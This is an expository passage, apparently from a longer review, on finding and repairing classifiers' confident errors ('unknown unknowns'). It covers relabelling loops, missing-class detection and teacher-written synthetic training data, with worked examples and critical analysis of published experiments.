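| 3 | 1.78 | −1.72 | cat, 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.53 | −1.97 | dog, 0.61 |

The boundary has turned until the white dog lies on the correct side. White cats and black dogs keep their old scores, because for them the two changes cancel out. The classifier has never seen a black cat, but it now labels black cats "cat" with a confidence of 0.61, whereas before it labeled them "dog" with 0.92.

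After the third step, the white dog no longer counts as an unknown unknown at a threshold of 0.65, although the classifier still labels it a cat.

A more flexible classifier, such as a large network, might instead change its boundary only around this one dog. That lowers the training loss just as well but leaves other white dogs classified as cats. Relabelling several white dogs of different breeds makes this less likely.

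### Alternating search and retraining

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) repeated the cycle of search and retraining many times, using photographs of birds, zebras, trains, airplanes, giraffes and clocks from MS COCO, a public captioned collection. The first training set held about 1,000 photographs of only birds, zebras and trains, so the classifier got every airplane, giraffe and clock wrong, with a mean confidence of 0.785. Those three classes were missing from the training set, like the lorry in the earlier example, so relabelling the errors also gives the classifier new categories.

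In each round, the classifier labelled about 1,000 photographs of all six kinds. For every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.65, a program made two lists of the 100 most similar photographs, one based on the image features the classifier used and the other on the words in people's descriptions. A prediction was suspect if the two lists differed a lot. The program moved the 100 most suspect photographs into the training set, with the most frequent noun in the descriptions as the label. The descriptions came from five existing captions per photograph, which simulated crowd work.

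One version of the loop added only photographs from the three missing classes, which assumes the team already knows which classes are missing. With this version, the classifier's errors, as shares of all predictions, changed as follows.

| Rounds of retraining | Errors on missing classes | Errors on original classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 9.1% | 5.6% |

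Overall accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, but the error rate on birds, zebras and trains also rose, from 5.7% to 11.2%. Some increase was likely, since a classifier that can label photographs as airplanes can also mislabel a bird as one. The second version could add photographs of any class and took 18 rounds to reach a similar result, with 10.5% and 5.7% in the two columns. Only 55 of the first 100 photographs it picked came from the missing classes.

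About 100 training photographs per missing class were enough for an F1 score of around 0.8, and using more than 200 helped little, so a team could have stopped after about half the rounds.

The labelling cost is harder to defend. The program needs descriptions of all 1,000 photographs before it can choose 100, which means 5,000 captions at five people per photograph. But the labels come from the same captions, so a team that had paid for them could find the errors without the search, by comparing the most frequent noun in each photograph's captions with the classifier's prediction.

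The classifier's confidence in its remaining errors on missing classes fell significantly within the first two rounds. Han and colleagues count this as a success because a low-confidence check can catch those errors. However, confidence in correct predictions also fell at first, so reviewers would have had to read more correct predictions too.

Dong and colleagues also retrain during the search, but they retrain a second network and leave the original classifier unchanged. Their method first clusters the test images and asks the oracle about images whose cluster doesn't match the classifier's label. It trains the second network on the answers, uses it to label the remaining images, and then asks the oracle about those that the second network and the classifier label differently. In their test with black cats missing from the training data, the method worked fairly well despite bad labels.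 With an oracle that was wrong 30% of the time, it found about 320 confident errors, while the coverage search of Bansal and Weld found fewer than 200. The original classifier still makes all of these errors, so a team would have to replace it with the second network or send the images the two label differently to a person.

### Found errors are a biased sample

A search finds some kinds of error much more easily than others, because bandit algorithms and paid workers both tend to return to whatever worked last. The search also excludes errors just below the confidence threshold.

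In a comparison by Han and colleagues, the number of errors a search found was a poor guide to how much retraining would improve the classifier. The version of their search that could pick any class found more confident errors than the coverage search. But retraining on the coverage search's photographs gave better F1 scores on the missing classes until each method had added about 500 photographs. Their own search had picked many airplanes and too few giraffes and clocks.

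Adding only errors can also teach the classifier a new shortcut. In the earlier example of 120 film reviews that quote the publicity, the classifier was wrong on 100 and right on 20. Suppose the 100 errors are negative reviews, the other 20 are positive, and the original training set contained no reviews of this kind. If the team adds only the errors, every training review that quotes publicity is negative. The retrained classifier may learn that quotation marks around a slogan mean a bad review, and then fail on the 20 it used to get right. The remedy is to add correctly classified reviews from the same group too, which usually needs no extra labelling because the oracle has already labelled some during the search.

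The bias is even more misleading in a test set. The original classifier scores 0% on a collection of its own errors by construction, so almost any change will look like progress. Suppose it makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and the team retrains it on the same data from a different random starting point. The new version also makes 100 errors on those inputs, but only 70 are the same. Accuracy on the old errors rises from 0% to 30%, although overall accuracy is still 90%.

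A random sample of new inputs avoids this problem and also reveals errors that the repair introduced. A second test set, with inputs chosen by their description, can cover the suspected blind spot. Han and colleagues drew a new random test set each round, but they drew it from the photographs left over after earlier picks, so the later test sets may have been slightly easier.

### Estimating where examples are missing

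*Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018) describes a method meant to fill gaps in the training data without an oracle or any test data. The paper defines an "unknown unknown" as an example that exists in the test data but is absent from the training data, whatever the classifier's confidence. The method needs training data from several overlapping sources, because duplicates contain information about what is missing. Many examples are probably missing if most appear only once, and few if the sources keep supplying the same ones.

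Suppose several people list basketball players, and their 200 entries name 120 different players. Fifty players appear once, 60 twice and 10 three times. With $n$ entries, $c$ different players and $f_1$ players who appear once, the estimated coverage of the list and the estimated total are

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} = 1 - \frac{50}{200} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{c}{\hat{C}} = \frac{120}{0.75} = 160$$

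About 40 players are therefore missing. The full formula, Chao92, adds a correction when some players are much more likely than others to be listed. The correction is zero for these numbers.

The method sorts the training data by the feature most closely correlated with the label, divides it into groups and estimates how many examples are missing from each. It can then weight the existing examples in each group by that group's share of the total missing. If the estimates for three groups are 150, 400 and 50, their examples get weights of 0.25, 0.67 and 0.08. Or it can add the missing number of synthetic examples to each group.

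One way to make these is interpolation. The program picks a random example $x$ and one of its nearest neighbours $x'$, then computes each feature $f$ of the new example as

$$u_f = x_f + g_f\,(x'_f - x_f)$$

where $g_f$ is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Take two cats with a brightness of 0.30 and 0.20 and fur 4 cm and 2 cm long. If the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.25, the new cat has a brightness of $0.30 + 0.5 \times (-0.10) = 0.25$ and fur of $4 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 3.5$ cm. No choice of random numbers can give a cat darker than 0.20, so these two cats can never produce a black one at 0.05. A second technique fits a smooth probability density to the group and samples from it, so its examples can fall somewhat outside the observed range.

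In a test on the fuel consumption of cars, with training data mostly from one of three cities, sampling from the density greatly reduced the prediction error. Interpolation did not do very well, and weighting did worst. Chung and colleagues think sampling from the density helped because it can produce values beyond those observed.

They also tested cat and dog pictures, with black dogs and non-black cats in the training set. Weighting helped only slightly, because the training set had no black cats to give more weight to. Adding synthetic examples worked better than weighting and better than two existing methods that had access to the unlabelled test pictures. It isn't obvious why, since mixing pictures of pale cats produces more pictures of pale cats. Perhaps the darkest cats in the training set were close enough to black. The synthetic pictures were also blurred, which may have changed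 what the network learned in ways unrelated to the missing black cats.

The researchers expect the method to work when the gap is systematic and the missing examples resemble rare ones already in the data. If nothing in the training set resembles the missing group, there is little data on which to base either the estimate or the interpolation.

### Trapping missing classes at deployment

Abrahao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples*, look for the gap in the inputs that arrive after deployment. Their method, Random Test Sampling and Cross-Validation, also needs no oracle. For a classifier with $m$ categories, it works as follows:

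1. Draw a random sample of deployment inputs, give them all the dummy label $m+1$ and add them to the training set.
2. Split this enlarged set into parts, and predict the labels of each part with a classifier trained on the others. This is cross-validation.
3. Keep the sampled inputs that are still assigned to $m+1$, discard the rest of the sample and train the final classifier with $m+1$ categories.

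Suppose the training set has 1,000 cats, 1,000 dogs and 1,000 rabbits, and a sample of 300 deployment pictures contains 100 lorries and about 67 of each animal. The sampled cats carry the dummy label, but they resemble the 1,000 pictures labelled "cat", so cross-validation assigns most of them to "cat" and the method discards them. The lorries resemble only other lorries, which all have the dummy label, so they stay in the extra category. A sample ten times as large would contain about 670 cats with the dummy label, and many of them would stay in the extra category too. The experiments used the test set as deployment data, and the best sample size was 6% to 10% of it, depending on the dataset.

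Abrahao and colleagues also derive how different the missing class has to be. They model each class as a round cloud of points with a normal distribution. If all clouds have the same spread $\sigma$, their condition for keeping members of the missing class in the extra category, and out of a known class $k$, simplifies to

$$D^2 \geq 4\sigma^2 \ln \frac{1 - P_k}{P_u}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the centres of the two classes, and $P_k$ and $P_u$ are their shares of the deployment data. With $P_k$ at 30%, a missing class that makes up 10% of inputs has to be at least $2.8\sigma$ away. One that makes up 1% has to be at least $4.1\sigma$ away. The method therefore has more trouble with rare classes, which are also the ones a team is most likely to have overlooked.

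In a test on handwritten letters with some letters missing from training, the method raised the F1 score from 54.2% to 91.3%. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it detected 99.7% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 85.1% for a baseline that uses the network's confidence. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it was given a sample of house numbers before the test.

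The extra category groups all the missing classes under one label, so the final classifier can avoid calling a lorry a cat but can't identify it as a lorry. A white dog would ideally get the label "dog", but the best this method can do is put it in the extra category. If the classifier's features make white dogs look like white cats, cross-validation will probably assign them to "cat" and the method will discard them.

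### Removing a concept from the training data

With *ESCAPE*, the program that lets users mark a concept such as grass, a person can also correct the error without new examples or labels. The program represents each training picture by a list of numbers from inside the network. It averages the same kind of numbers over the marked patches of grass to get a concept vector $c$. For the pictures most strongly associated with grass, it then replaces the picture's vector $v$ with

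$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\, c$$

This removes the part of $v$ that points along $c$, the grass direction. For example, if $v = (3, 1)$ and $c = (1, 1)$, then $v \cdot c = 4$ and $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 2$, so $v' = (3, 1) - 2 \times (1, 1) = (1, -1)$. The new vector has no component along $c$, so a classifier trained on such vectors is less likely to learn to associate grass with dogs.

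Ahn and colleagues tested this on a set of cat and dog pictures, after removing some to strengthen the link between grass and dogs. Changing 200 pictures cut the measured association by about half and raised accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%. Applying the same change to 200 random pictures lowered accuracy to 91.5%, so the choice of pictures mattered. Gains on the other datasets were below one percentage point. The accuracy figures cover all predictions, so they don't show how many confident errors the change corrected.

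A person has to notice the concept first. In a study with 22 participants, 11 used *ESCAPE* and 11 used a simple list of pictures with predictions and confidences. Seven *ESCAPE* users noticed the link between grass and dogs, compared with one list user, and eight noticed the link between cages and cats, compared with two. But only one of the 22 noticed the link between red or pink objects and cats, and only one the link between blue backgrounds or jeans and dogs.

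The network's concept may also be broader than the word a person gives it. When an expert examined "cage", the pictures most closely associated with it included tiles, leashes and floor rugs, apparently because they all have stripes or grids. Removing that direction would affect more than cages and could remove something useful along with the shortcut.

### How far relabelling reaches

If relabelling repairs only what a search has found, a team can never use it to fix a blind spot it hasn't seen. The argument has four premises:

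1. Relabelling adds only errors that someone has found.
2. An unseen blind spot has contributed none of these errors.
3. A training example changes predictions only on inputs that the classifier treats as similar to it.
4. The classifier does not treat inputs in an unseen blind spot as similar to the errors already found.

Relabelling therefore leaves the unseen blind spot unchanged. The first two premises are true by definition. The third is roughly right, although retraining a large network slightly changes many predictions, and some of those changes may help by chance.

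The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because two blind spots can look unrelated to a person and still come from the same shortcut. In the two-feature example, the classifier got both white dogs and black cats wrong because it relied on colour, and relabelling a white dog corrected both errors. The classifier that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe also had access to whiskers and nose shape, so a few relabelled white dogs could shift it towards features that work for every colour.

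Repairing a classifier with more labelled examples depends on it having a better feature available. More examples hardly help with the hidden classes in *Exploratory machine learning with unknown unknowns*, because the recorded features do not distinguish them. In such cases, the team has to record a new feature for each input. *AnchorViz*, a visual tool for finding prediction errors, lets users add either a label or a new feature and then check the retrained classifier.

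The reply also fails for missing classes, because a classifier cannot learn the label "giraffe" from relabelled airplanes. Han and colleagues' loop corrected errors on giraffes only because it eventually found and labelled some.

An experiment could test whether repairing known errors also corrects undiscovered ones caused by the same shortcut. A team could retrain the classifier on relabelled white dogs alone, then measure its error rate on black cats, which neither the search nor the training had included. If that rate falls, the repair has also reduced errors in a blind spot that the search missed. If only white dogs improve, the classifier has probably learned an exception for them and kept its rule about colour.

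## Generating training data from an explanation of the error

Relabelling adds one discovered error at a time to the training data, and it corrects other errors only if the classifier treats them as similar to the one added. Lippmann and colleagues try to correct more errors from each one found. A teacher, either a person or a larger language model, explains the error and then writes new training examples based on the explanation.

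Lippmann uses the term "targeted knowledge injection" for adding information to a model in response to observed failures, with the aim of filling the knowledge gap that caused them without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The missing information can be a fact, such as what an acronym stands for in a particular field, or context or structure. Developers can train the model on synthetic examples containing the information, or include it as extra text in the model's input without changing its weights. Lippmann uses only training examples to reduce unknown unknowns.

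"Knowledge" is a slightly too strong word here. If a synonym fools a sentiment classifier, the classifier probably lacks a reliable link between a word and a judgement, rather than lacking a fact.

### From a confident error to a training example

Lippmann and colleagues apply the method to three tasks with two classes each. In IMDB, the classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The classifiers are BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, and Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion. The procedure has six steps:

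1. **Collect errors.** Run the trained classifier on the validation set and keep the wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 0.65. To get more errors, perturb the texts first with TextFooler or DeepWordBug.
2. **Abstraction.** Give the teacher one error and ask for a pattern that may have caused it and could cause others.
3. **Extrapolation.** Give the teacher that pattern and ask for a different one that may cause errors not yet found.
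4. **Writing.** Ask the teacher to write a new example from each explanation and to label it.
5. **Filtering.** Discard texts that are nonsensical, repeated, shorter than 40 characters or too unlike the training data.
6. **Retraining.** Add the remaining examples to the training set and train the classifier again.

Abstractions and extrapolations each number 1% of the training set, so together they add 2%, which is 73 examples for MRPC, 500 for IMDB and 2,095 for QNLI. The researchers chose these amounts to balance effectiveness against the computation required, and left finding the best split between abstraction and extrapolation to future work.

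The similarity filter uses BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's numerical representations of their words. A new text must score at least 0.5 against samples from the training data. This keeps out text unrelated to the task, but a strict filter would also reject useful examples, since the kinds of text missing from the training data should look somewhat different from it. A threshold of 0.5 is probably too low to reject many of these, because any two pieces of ordinary English usually have an unadjusted BERTScore above 0.5.

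BERT is then trained for ten passes over the enlarged training set. Llama is trained for three, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

### What the teacher gets to see

When the teacher is a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in these experiments), the abstraction prompt contains the original text, the perturbed text, the name of the task and a statement that a classifier misclassified the sample with high confidence. The teacher has to propose a specific pattern, which may involve meaning, syntax, particular words or something else. It gives its reasoning separately because the researchers found that this made the answers clearer and easier to use in later steps.

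The extrapolation prompt contains the existing explanation and an instruction to write a new one on the same topic with a different pattern. The writing prompt contains an instruction to write one varied and detailed text that follows the explanation and "could have a similar effect on the classification algorithm", and to label it.

None of the three prompts has a place for the true label or the classifier's wrong one, so the teacher isn't told whether the classifier mistook criticism for praise or the reverse. The extrapolation and writing prompts mention the two texts but have no place to insert them, so the teacher could see the texts at those steps only if the abstraction exchange was still part of the conversation. Every printed prompt is written for a pair of texts, although the method also allows errors found without perturbation.

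Human teachers, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, did much the same tasks in surveys. They first saw two worked examples, while the language model got none because examples tended to make its texts too alike. In one example, "story" becomes "narrative" and "refusing" becomes "unable". The sample answer is that replacing "story" with its synonym may have caused the wrong prediction. This repeats one of the two changes without explaining why a classifier would react to it, and participants who followed the example would have done the same.

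People worked only from explanations by other people, and the language model only from its own.

### One film review from start to finish

Lippmann and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a review of a film padded with footage of highways, planes and soldiers. The reviewer calls the director's use of this footage "haphazard", which a perturbation changes to "thoughtless". The review is still unfavourable, so the classifier's confident error was presumably to label it positive.

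| Teacher | Step | Explanation | New example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Abstraction | "Haphazard" can be intentional, while "thoughtless" suggests unwillingness | The scenes feel slapped together by a director who had the skill but didn't try |
| GPT-3.5 | Abstraction | The new adjective may change how the director's skill comes across | The invented film *Skyward Dreams* had potential, but its stock footage of cities and planes feels thoughtless |
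| Person | Extrapolation | A word like "bad" may have been swapped for "evil" | The computer effects were "straight up evil" and ruined the immersion |
| GPT-3.5 | Extrapolation | The word "hypocrite" may seem negative to some people and not to others | The hero of the invented film *The Final Betrayal* preaches loyalty but betrays his friends |

Neither abstraction explains why a classifier would treat "thoughtless" as praise. The person's abstraction only compares the meanings of two words. GPT-3.5's abstraction suggests that the swap changed the review's sentiment. If it had, the changed prediction might have been correct, leaving no error to explain. A prompt that included the true label would have ruled this out.

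The person's extrapolation stays close to the original problem, since using "evil" for "bad" is another case of an awkward synonym. GPT-3.5 writes about "hypocrite" as if it were in the review, but the word does not appear in the part of the review that the researchers print. If the prompt did not include the review, that would explain the mismatch.

In another example, the classifier labels "I'm honestly so dejected" as positive. The abstraction attributes the error to less common words such as "dejected", and the extrapolation attributes it to the uncommon word "despairing". These patterns are nearly the same, so the new example, about despairing farmers watching their crops wither, probably targets the same weakness.

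### The argument for the method

The reasoning behind the procedure depends on five premises:

1. Confident errors share causes.
2. A teacher that sees only the text can name the cause.
3. An example written from that explanation falls in the blind spot.
4. The example has the right label.
5. Retraining on it also corrects errors that nobody has found.

Suppose the teacher names the real cause 60% of the time, half of the examples written from a correct explanation fall in the blind spot, and 95% of those have the right label. Then $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 = 28.5\%$ of the new examples fall in the blind spot and have the right label, or about 140 of the 500 film reviews.

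Most of the other 360 would do little harm, because a correctly labelled review that misses the blind spot is just one more training review. The method could therefore reduce confident errors even if many explanations are wrong. For the same reason, a reduction is weak evidence that the explanations are right, so each premise needs its own test.

### Do confident errors share causes?

Earlier results from Attenberg and colleagues and from Lakkaraju and colleagues are fairly good evidence that errors on ordinary inputs have something in common. This is less clear for errors produced by an attack program. TextFooler chooses replacement words separately for each text, so what its errors have in common may come from the program. For example, it may often pick unusual synonyms, which real reviewers may rarely use.

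The Delft procedure also makes little use of causes that several errors share. Lippmann and colleagues want explanations that cover several errors in a cluster, but the abstraction prompt gives the teacher one pair at a time, and the procedure has no step that groups the errors. A teacher given ten errors together could discard explanations that fit only one of them.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) comes closer to this. In its method, the context for each new example includes a cluster of failures, a description of the failure and the failed example.

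### Can the teacher name the cause?

An original text and its perturbed version are better evidence about the cause of an error than a single misclassified review. The two texts differ only in the perturbation, so if the prediction changes, the perturbation caused the change.

It is much less clear which part of the perturbation did this. Film reviews in the dataset average 230 words, and Lippmann and colleagues report that TextFooler changed 4.59% of the words, or about ten per review, when it attacked the original BERT classifier. The effect may be spread across all of the changed words.

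Suppose a classifier adds up a score for "positive" and turns it into a probability, as in the earlier examples. A negative review starts at −1.2, which gives "negative" a confidence of 0.77. Ten word swaps add 0.2 each, so the score rises to 0.8 and the classifier predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.69. A teacher might then attribute the error to "thoughtless", one of the ten. But making only that swap raises the score to −1.0, and the classifier still predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.73. The word did contribute to the error, but the classifier would probably still label new examples built around it correctly.

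The students in Johnson's study often formed wrong hypotheses from 20 images, and the Delft teacher has only one error to work from. Lippmann's dissertation predicts that the blind spots the teacher identifies will correlate strongly with experts' assessments, but the experiments on this method compare error counts and accuracy and do not report this correlation. Even a strong correlation would show only that the explanations seem plausible to experts.

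A team can test an explanation without retraining the classifier. It could collect 50 new negative reviews that contain "haphazard", replace that word with "thoughtless" and run the classifier on both versions. If the replacement raises the number of errors from 4 to 20, "thoughtless" affects the classifier beyond the original review. An increase from 4 to only 5 would mean that the teacher has probably named the wrong cause.

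### Does the new example fall in the blind spot?

The simplest test is to run the original classifier on the new example and see whether it fails. The Delft procedure, as described, does not include this step. In the introduction to the dissertation, Lippmann mentions a loop of characterising, synthesising and verifying by ground truth or a strong teacher, but the detailed description has no such loop. Ground truth or a strong teacher could confirm that a new review is negative, but only the classifier's own prediction can show that it misclassifies the review.

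Some of the printed examples look easy. The person's review built on "thoughtless" also describes the scenes as slapped together "with no care at all", and a text built on "dejected" adds that there is no end in sight. A classifier might well get both right from the other words, even if it misreads "thoughtless" or "dejected".

Easy examples also have less effect on retraining, because the gap between the predicted and correct probabilities is smaller. Suppose a teacher writes 100 examples, and the classifier gets 20 wrong with a confidence of 0.9 and 80 right with a confidence of 0.95. The gaps add up to $20 \times 0.9 = 18$ for the errors and $80 \times 0.05 = 4$ for the rest, so the 20 errors supply about four fifths of the initial training signal. If the classifier got all 100 wrong with a confidence of 0.9, the total gap would be 90, about four times as large. The team should still keep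 some examples that the classifier gets right, to avoid the shortcuts that come from training on errors alone.

The check would need only 2,095 extra predictions for the largest task. It would be most useful for the explanations produced by extrapolation, because no observed error supports them. If the classifier fails on several new texts about hypocrites, the team has found a new blind spot, and if it gets all of them right, the team can drop the idea. Without the check, half of the explanations are guesses that nobody has tested against the classifier's behaviour.

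The search methods of Ribeiro and Lundberg and of Vandenhof and Law run the classifier on every new text. A team could add the same check between the writing and filtering steps of the Delft procedure without changing anything else.

### Is the label right?

The teacher also supplies the label, and the filters do not check it. This is probably fine for most film reviews. The correct label is less clear for the example about the hypocritical hero, because the printed part retells the plot and criticises a character without judging the film. If the teacher labelled it negative, the classifier would learn to treat a dishonest hero as a sign of a negative review.

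The writing prompt makes such cases more likely because the teacher has to write text that could mislead a classifier and give that text a definite label. One easy way to mislead a classifier is to write ambiguous text.

Labels are harder to get right in the tasks with two texts, because a single changed date can decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Lippmann and colleagues found that several participants had not fully understood the QNLI task. Their answers still passed the filters, which were meant to catch people who were not trying.

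Unchecked synthetic data can contain many errors. In the 2025 paper *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, 11 of 40 sampled training answers contained a clear factual error, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 43%. An older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the answers, and a single automated judge scored them. The error rate should be much lower for a choice between "positive" and "negative", because these were full answers with many facts to get wrong.

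Label errors matter more when a team keeps only the examples the classifier appears to get wrong. Suppose a teacher writes 2,000 examples and mislabels 5% of them, and the classifier is right about 90% of all the texts.

| Teacher's label | Examples | Classifier disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,900 | 190 |
| Wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 2,000 | 280 |

As in a search for confident errors, a large share of the apparent failures are labelling mistakes. Here they account for 90 of the 280, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 32% among the examples the check selects. A team that adds the check therefore also needs someone to review the labels of those examples, though reading 280 is less work than reading 2,000.

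*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* includes a separate checker for synthetic examples. An example enters the training set only if the checker finds it valid, which includes having correct output, and faithful to both the description of the failure and the requested kind of change. This would probably have rejected a plot summary with a doubtful label, and perhaps a text that strays from its explanation. But a valid and faithful example can still be easy for the classifier, so a team would also want to see the classifier's prediction.

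### Does retraining reach errors that nobody has found?

New examples correct unseen errors under the same condition as relabelled ones, but they may have the advantage of variety. The classifier can memorise the whole of a single relabelled review, whereas if a team adds ten reviews of different films that share only the word "thoughtless", that word is the most consistent clue to their labels.

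The Delft procedure doesn't fully exploit this, because the teacher writes only one example per explanation. The variety appears only if several errors happen to lead to similar explanations. The procedure can also create a new shortcut. If "thoughtless" occurs only in negative training reviews, the classifier may give a lower score to a glowing review of a comedy about a thoughtless husband. A few positive reviews with the same word would help prevent this, but the teacher isn't prompted to write matched examples with the opposite label.

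In a separate experiment, the researchers created blind spots by removing training reviews that contained certain positive or negative words. They then wrote the explanations themselves, and GPT-3.5 turned these into new sentences. The number of confident errors fell after retraining. This is evidence that generating sentences from a correct explanation and retraining on them reduces confident errors. It doesn't show whether a teacher would have found the explanation, because the people who wrote it had created the blind spot.

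In the main experiments, nobody knew where the real blind spots were, so Lippmann and colleagues describe the lower error counts as indirect evidence that some of these blind spots had disappeared.

### Other methods that start from a model's errors

*Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025) describes a method that generates training data for small language models in two ways. In one, a language model uses an analysis of patterns to draft strategies for new data, then applies each strategy to randomly chosen training examples. In the other, the program collects the small model's wrong answers on its own training set, and a language model writes examples that reinforce the right answers. A second language model checks the quality of the data and gives feedback to the model that wrote it. The small model trains on the results in the next round.

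The feedback improves on a fixed filter because the teacher can repair a poor example instead of discarding it. Using training errors is less suitable for unknown unknowns. The earlier classifier that relied on colour made no training errors, so this method would not have revealed that it fails on a white dog. The Delft procedure collects errors from the validation set, whose answers the classifier hasn't memorised. But the validation set will also miss this failure if it came from the same pool as the training data.

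The same idea works somewhat differently for images. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reads text in pictures. Its errors are similar to a classifier's, although it is not a classifier in the sense used so far. During training, a program compares the model's output with the correct text and looks for patterns by task, content and visual features. It then reconstructs a difficult image, compares the copy with the original and adjusts the copy's text, fonts, layout and image damage. Finally, it uses the result to make variants that keep whatever made the original hard to read.

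Suppose the model misreads a faded receipt in a narrow font. The program could generate more receipts with the same fading and font but different shops, items and prices. Since the program sets the text in each picture, that text should also serve as the correct label, which removes most of the labelling problem. Labels for generated film reviews are less reliable, because nobody can set a review's sentiment as exactly as the words on a receipt.

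The same report distinguishes failure-driven synthesis from coverage-driven synthesis, which adds more of whatever is rare in the training data. For example, handwritten receipts may be rare but easy for the model, while faded ones may be common and still cause most of its errors. Coverage-driven synthesis would then add handwritten receipts, while failure-driven synthesis would add faded ones.

Xiaomi's team also analyzes errors only on training images and keeps each image in the same partition as its near-duplicates and synthetic variants. Otherwise, the model could train on a variant of a validation image and then score well on the original. Lippmann and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the final error count on a separate test set, but their validation set can no longer give an independent estimate once the teacher has written training examples from the errors on it.

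The generator should be rewarded when the classifier is confident and a reliable label contradicts it, much as Attenberg and colleagues paid their workers. Rewarding it for texts on which the classifier is uncertain would suit unknown unknowns poorly, as uncertainty sampling does, because the classifier makes these errors with high confidence.

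## What the experiments on targeted data show

Lippmann and colleagues tested their procedure on film reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences (MRPC) and questions with possible answers (QNLI). They retrained BERT and Llama 2 7B on examples from GPT-3.5 or crowd workers, then perturbed the test inputs and counted the confident errors, using a confidence threshold of $\tau = 0.65$. The count fell in 23 of 24 comparisons with the original classifiers. However, most of the drop seems to have occurred because the classifiers became less confident in their wrong answers, and retraining corrected far fewer errors than the drop in the count.

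### Confident errors before and after retraining

The experiments cover 12 settings, which combine three tasks, two classifiers and two attacks. In the table, "words" means TextFooler's word swaps and "characters" means DeepWordBug's misspellings. The test sets contain 1,725 inputs for MRPC, 12,500 for IMDB and 5,463 for QNLI.

| Task | Classifier | Attack | Original | Relabelling | Language model's data | People's data |
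|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | BERT | words | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| MRPC | BERT | characters | 936 | 898 | 882 | 802 |
| MRPC | Llama | words | 301 | 277 | 149 | 144 |
| MRPC | Llama | characters | 293 | 268 | 164 | 140 |
| IMDB | BERT | words | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| IMDB | BERT | characters | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,448 | 1,412 |
| IMDB | Llama | words | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
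| IMDB | Llama | characters | 810 | 742 | 689 | 702 |
| QNLI | BERT | words | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
| QNLI | BERT | characters | 2,597 | 1,907 | 1,746 | 2,325 |
| QNLI | Llama | words | 879 | 856 | 741 | 857 |
| QNLI | Llama | characters | 952 | 929 | 890 | 924 |

Averaged over the 12 settings, the count fell by 23.4% with the language model's data, 21.7% with people's data and 8.0% with relabelling. The average for people's data depends heavily on one task, MRPC, where the count fell by 43.7%, compared with 18.7% on IMDB and 2.6% on QNLI. The language model's data cut the count by 27.7% on MRPC, 23.8% on IMDB and 18.8% on QNLI.

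The paper's introduction gives averages of 22.37% for the language model and 15.78% for people, neither of which matches the table. The preprint by Lippmann and colleagues has the same two figures. Adding up the counts from all 12 settings before taking the percentage gives 22.4% and 15.4%, which is close, so the introduction's figures may come from an earlier version of the results.

The comparison with relabelling may also be less even than it looks. Both methods had a budget of 2% of the training set, or 2,095 examples for QNLI. The errors to relabel came from a validation set of 5,463 inputs, the same size as the test set. On the test set, the original Llama made only 879 and 952 confident errors under the two attacks, and BERT made 1,923 under word swaps. If the validation set was similar, it had too few errors to fill the relabelling budget in these three of the four QNLI settings.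 In the fourth, BERT under character changes, there were about 2,600 errors, and relabelling cut the count by 26.6%, far more than in any other setting. The teacher writes two new examples for each error, which helps when errors are scarce, but this benefit doesn't depend on identifying why the classifier failed.

All these counts are for perturbed inputs. The original BERT classified 94.84% of the unperturbed film reviews correctly, so it made about 645 errors on them, whether confident or not. After word swaps, it made 1,882 confident errors. The paper does not report how many of the errors on unperturbed reviews were confident, which is the number that would matter most to a company whose users write ordinary reviews.

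### Blind spots created on purpose

In the smaller test, Lippmann and colleagues created the blind spots themselves. They used film reviews, word swaps and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that starts without any training on other text. They chose 600 positive and 600 negative words and removed the training reviews that contained them. Film reviews are long and full of such words, so only about a tenth of the training set remained. For comparison, they also cut the full training set to about the same size by removing reviews at random.

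| Reviews removed | Reviews left | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Fall | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 1,725 | 784 | 54.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Random | 2,500 | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31.5% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| With positive words | 2,439 | 4,607 | 1,201 | 73.9% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| With negative words | 3,138 | 4,394 | 845 | 80.8% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
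| With some of each | 2,438 | 9,231 | 2,331 | 74.7% | 73.9% | 74.0% |

The falls of 74% to 81% are much larger than the 31.5% for random removal, which is the fairest comparison because the training sets were about equally small. This is decent evidence that the effect of examples written for a known gap depends on the gap. It does not show that a teacher can find the gap, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

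The count also fell by more than half for the classifier trained on all 25,000 reviews, which had no deliberate gap. A large part of the effect may therefore come from retraining on extra sentences about films, regardless of what those sentences were meant to fix.

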